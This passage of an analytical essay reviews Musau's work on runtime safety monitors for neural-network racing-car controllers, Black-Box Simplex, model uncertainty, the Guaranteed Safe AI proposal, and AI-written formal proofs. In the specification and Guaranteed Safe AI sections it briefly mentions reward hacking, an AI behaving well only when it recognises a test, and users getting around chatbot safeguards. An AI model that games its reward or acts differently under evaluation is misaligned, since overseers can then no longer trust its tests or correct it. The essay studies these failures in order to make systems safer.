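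Black-Box Simplex, developed by Usama Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, addresses the problem of the unverified safety controller. Before the car carries out a new command, the monitor checks a complete escape plan that would follow it, such as braking to a standstill at the side of the track. If the plan is safe, the car carries out the command and the monitor stores the plan; otherwise, the car follows the last plan that passed. Because the monitor checks the safety controller's plan each time, that controller can be any program, even another neural network. In Musau's comparison, Black-Box Simplex is one of only three tools that can monitor learned controllers, but it lacks the guarantee on computing time that his own tool has. That may be an acceptable trade-off for the F1/10, since late checks were rare in his experiments and the unverified safety controller was a much larger gap in the safety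 argument.

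## Dependence on models and specifications, and what it means for AI safety

Like design-time proofs, Black-Box Simplex still needs a model of the car, because its monitor has to predict where each escape plan leads. The monitor starts from the car's measured state and checks again many times a second, so model errors have less time to build up than they do in a design-time proof. But if the model underestimates the braking distance, both methods can approve a command that ends in a crash. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor's predictions may be invalid if the model represents reality badly.

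### Controllers in unfamiliar conditions

Chapter III of Musau's dissertation reports how trained controllers performed outside the conditions they were trained in. Musau and his colleagues trained four networks to steer a simulated F1/10 at a constant one metre per second. Two learned by imitation, IL from drives on the Porto track and IL-3 from drives on Porto, Walker and Barca. The other two, DDPG and SAC, are named after their reinforcement learning algorithms and were trained only on Porto, with a reward for progress around the track.

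Each controller then had 30 runs of up to a minute in each simulated setting and 10 runs on the real car. The table shows the share of runs without a collision.

| Controller | Porto | Porto with cones | Porto at 1.5 m/s | Walker | Barca | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 100% | 0% | 93% | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| IL-3 | 100% | 0% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DDPG | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
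| SAC | 100% | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The Porto results alone did not show which controller to trust elsewhere. In 29 of 30 runs, SAC avoided traffic cones it had not encountered before, but it crashed in every run on Walker and Barca. IL-3 was safe on all three simulated tracks but crashed in all ten runs on the real car, after about 5.8 metres. The group suspects that IL-3 had learned to stay a metre from the left wall, which the laboratory track was too narrow to allow.

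SAC's perfect score on the real car also depends on what counts as a collision. The car bumped along the side of the track an average of 4.7 times per run. The group counted such bumps as collisions in the simulator but not on the real car, because they did not damage the track and the F1/10 competition would have allowed them.

Musau distinguishes two causes of failure. In a model mismatch, a command doesn't have the expected effect, perhaps because the wheels slip or the car is going faster than it did in training. In a domain mismatch, the controller receives inputs unlike those it trained on, such as cones or a fork in the track. The imitation controllers handled a higher speed better, probably because they kept to the middle of the track, which left more room for error. No controller was consistently best with unfamiliar inputs.

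A monitor is more useful against a domain mismatch than a model mismatch. If a fork in the track confuses the network, the monitor can still predict that the steering command leads into a wall. In a model mismatch, the monitor's prediction may be wrong too. The group had to fit the bicycle model separately to the simulated car and the real one, and the constants were very different. The real car's acceleration constant was 52% higher, and its motor constant was about one-ninth as large. The constants can partly offset one another, so the two cars' motion probably differed less than the constants did.

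### Allowing for error in the model

An ordinary differential equation gives the car one rate of change in each state, so each starting point leads to one path. To allow for error, Musau and colleagues used a differential inclusion, which permits a set of rates in each state and therefore many possible paths from each starting point. The monitor has to keep all of these paths clear of obstacles.

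They measured the downside of this caution in more than 6,000 one-minute experiments. In one series, they widened the intervals around the constants of the bicycle model. The monitor used either the car's exact position from the simulator or estimates from a particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the car's position and heading and refines them with sensor readings. With the filter, the monitor had to consider every guess. The table shows the size of the reachable set and the share of time the camera network was in control. The sizes count overlapping boxes more than once, so only their growth is meaningful.

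| Uncertainty in the constants | Set size, exact position | Network in control | Set size, estimated position | Network in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9 | 80% | 10.2 | 77% |
| 10% | 7.5 | 80% | 16.2 | 73% |
| 20% | 14.6 | 63% | 23.5 | 58% |
| 30% | 24.1 | 45% | 34.4 | 42% |
| 40% | 39.4 | 37% | 591.9 | 18% |
| 45% | 47.7 | 38% | 2,443.2 | 2% |

With exact positions, allowing for 10% uncertainty did not reduce how much the network drove, although it more than doubled the size of the set. At 30%, the network drove less than half the time. The paper calls the growth exponential, but with exact positions the sizes fit a square law better, as expected if the boxes grow longer and wider in proportion to the uncertainty. With estimated positions, the set suddenly became enormous between 35% and 40%, and at 45% the safety controller did almost all the driving.

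Uncertainty about the opponents' position and speed greatly enlarged their reachable sets, but this affected the car only when an opponent was close. The network's share of the driving therefore fell less than in the other experiments.

Even with the widest of these intervals, 45% either way, the real car's values would have fallen outside the range if the group had kept the simulated car's constants.

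In chapter VII, Musau admits that he chose his intervals without assuming how the values inside them are distributed, and says the intervals need such assumptions to be meaningful. The proof doesn't need them, since it holds for every value in the interval. But without them an engineer can't say how often the real car's values will fall outside the interval. The choice between allowing 10% and 30% is then a matter of judgement, although it determines whether the network drives 80% or 45% of the time.

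A later approach is to learn the bounds while the system is running. Cao (2025), in *Safe Control of Partially Unknown Systems Leveraging Efficient Reachability*, estimates an unknown disturbance, such as ice on a road or wind around a drone, from observations. The reachable set starts wide and shrinks as observations come in. In 1,000 simulated runs, a controller that used bounds at several levels of probability performed better than one that used only the widest bounds, and neither hit the obstacle. A controller that used only narrow bounds reached the goal most often but was the only one to hit the obstacle. The guarantee now holds with high probability instead of certainty and depends on a statistical model of the disturbance, but this is still better than relying on an interval that nobody has measured.

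### What a specification leaves out

Better measurements do not help if the specification is wrong or if nobody can write one. Musau gives the example of perception, where nobody has formally defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian in an image, so there is nothing precise to prove about a network that does so. He suggests specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, but engineers then have to verify the whole vehicle at once, including the camera.

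For that they need a model of how the vehicle's position determines the image. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, built one for an aircraft that lands by camera. They used the geometry of a pinhole camera to work out which pixels the runway's edges would cover from each position, and expressed this calculation as a neural network with hand-chosen weights. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that maps the aircraft's position to its commands, which existing tools can verify. This works because the modelled world is simple. The runway is two line segments, every pixel is either on or off, and there are no rain, shadows or other aircraft.

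A yes-or-no property can also fail to capture a system's purpose. An underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline has to get close enough to inspect it without hitting it. A vehicle that never leaves the dock would satisfy the property "never hit anything" without inspecting anything. Musau argues that verification needs methods for reasoning about such trade-offs as well as strict limits.

The opposite problem arises when a system pursues its stated objective too well. Musau takes two examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and co-authors. The first is negative side effects. A robot told to move a box across a room may damage things on the way because nobody included them in its objective. The second is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Musau imagines a robot that is rewarded for each litre of spilled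 oil it collects, and so spills more oil to collect.

A proof that this robot maximises the oil it collects would be correct but useless. A separate rule against spilling oil would help, but designers would have to think of it first, and Musau notes that they may not be able to penalise every harmful action. The racing study contains a milder case. The reinforcement learning controllers were rewarded only for progress, so they learned to cut corners close to the walls, which worked on Porto but led to crashes elsewhere. Musau places side effects and reward hacking outside the scope of his dissertation. His monitor can stop a car from hitting a known wall, whatever reward was used to train the controller, but it cannot protect anything missing from its specification.

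### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI in general. Developers of sufficiently dangerous systems would have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, which outsiders can check, that the system meets the specification according to the model.

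The world model covers what Musau splits into a system model and an environment model. The comparison is not his, since his dissertation appeared two years before the proposal. But both draw on Sanjit Seshia, who is one of the proposal's 17 authors and whose work on verified AI Musau cites throughout chapter VII. In the proposal's example of an autonomous vehicle, which is close to Musau's design, monitors check whether the assumptions in the world model still hold, and a backup system with a more limited specification takes over if they do not.

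The first argument for the proposal is that testing has limits. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes these explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This seems to me their best argument, and it applies equally to Musau's intervals, because anyone can ask why he chose 10%.

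They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, though the guarantee weakens as that uncertainty grows. Suppose the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most *ε*. A system that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is one in a thousand, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A car that receives 20 commands a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds, so a guarantee over any useful period needs an extremely accurate model.

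They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs only one course of action that works, while a proof has to cover everything that might happen. People may also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises the modelling requirement in the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. One of their examples is a system that screens DNA orders and accepts only sequences whose risk of harmful use is provably low. He says this would require something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of human RNA does. The objection is strong against that example but not against a more modest one in the same paper, a DNA synthesiser that provably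 cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof is mostly about software, although what belongs on the list is still an open biological question.

People are even harder to model than cells. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a set of possible behaviours for each person in the model and requiring safety under all of them. Musau's intervals work the same way, and his experiments show the drawbacks this can have. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows any reaction to a chatbot's advice, hardly any advice will be provably safe, but someone has to justify ruling reactions out.

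Other replies narrow the claim. Agustin Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal does not promise a failure rate of zero, because the specification may set an acceptable probability of harm. The paper supports him, but a probability calculated from a poor world model is no more reliable than a proof based on one. Another critic, in the same discussion of the co-author's defence, considers useful over-approximations unrealistic and supports runtime monitoring, but says monitoring would be pointless if we had a guarantee. Musau's work suggests this last point is wrong, because the guarantee holds only while the model matches reality, and a monitor can check whether it still does.

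Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that correct behaviour is hard to specify in principle as well as in practice. Part of the argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete. As with neural networks, this result describes only the worst case.

### Proofs written by AI

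Musau's other practical concern was that formal methods need specialists. He cites a 2020 survey of more than 130 experts, of whom 63.8% said the steep learning curve limited the use of formal methods in industry. Engineers have to choose the right assumptions, express them in the language of a particular tool, and often start again for the next tool.

AI's role in formal proof has changed quickly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage, when Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult proof steps but still needed an expert as "project manager". Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification in translating verified code from the proof language Rocq into another, Lean. People defined once how to generate the specifications, and more translations could then be verified without more human oversight.

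Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* why it is acceptable for an unreliable AI system to write proofs. A small, verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so the AI system can try again until it succeeds. Musau's warning about faulty verifiers matters less when the program that must be trusted is this small.

The checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that mistakes in the trusted definitions behind a proof had weakened a theorem. The company found most of the problems only after building a tool that helped people review what Claude had proved. AI can also write specifications, which makes such reviews more important. Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026) describes AI agents that studied three existing codebases, wrote specifications for them, proved more than 1,200 theorems with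 almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

AI-written proofs could remove some of the uncertainty about autonomous vehicles. Musau, for example, had to assume that the Robot Operating System, which carries messages between the programs on the car, works correctly. Proofs could now test such assumptions, because the software's code is available in full and its meaning is precisely defined. They could also show that a drone's autopilot carries out its control equations exactly. But whether those equations keep the drone in the air in a strong gust depends on its weight, its motors and the wind, which people still have to measure.
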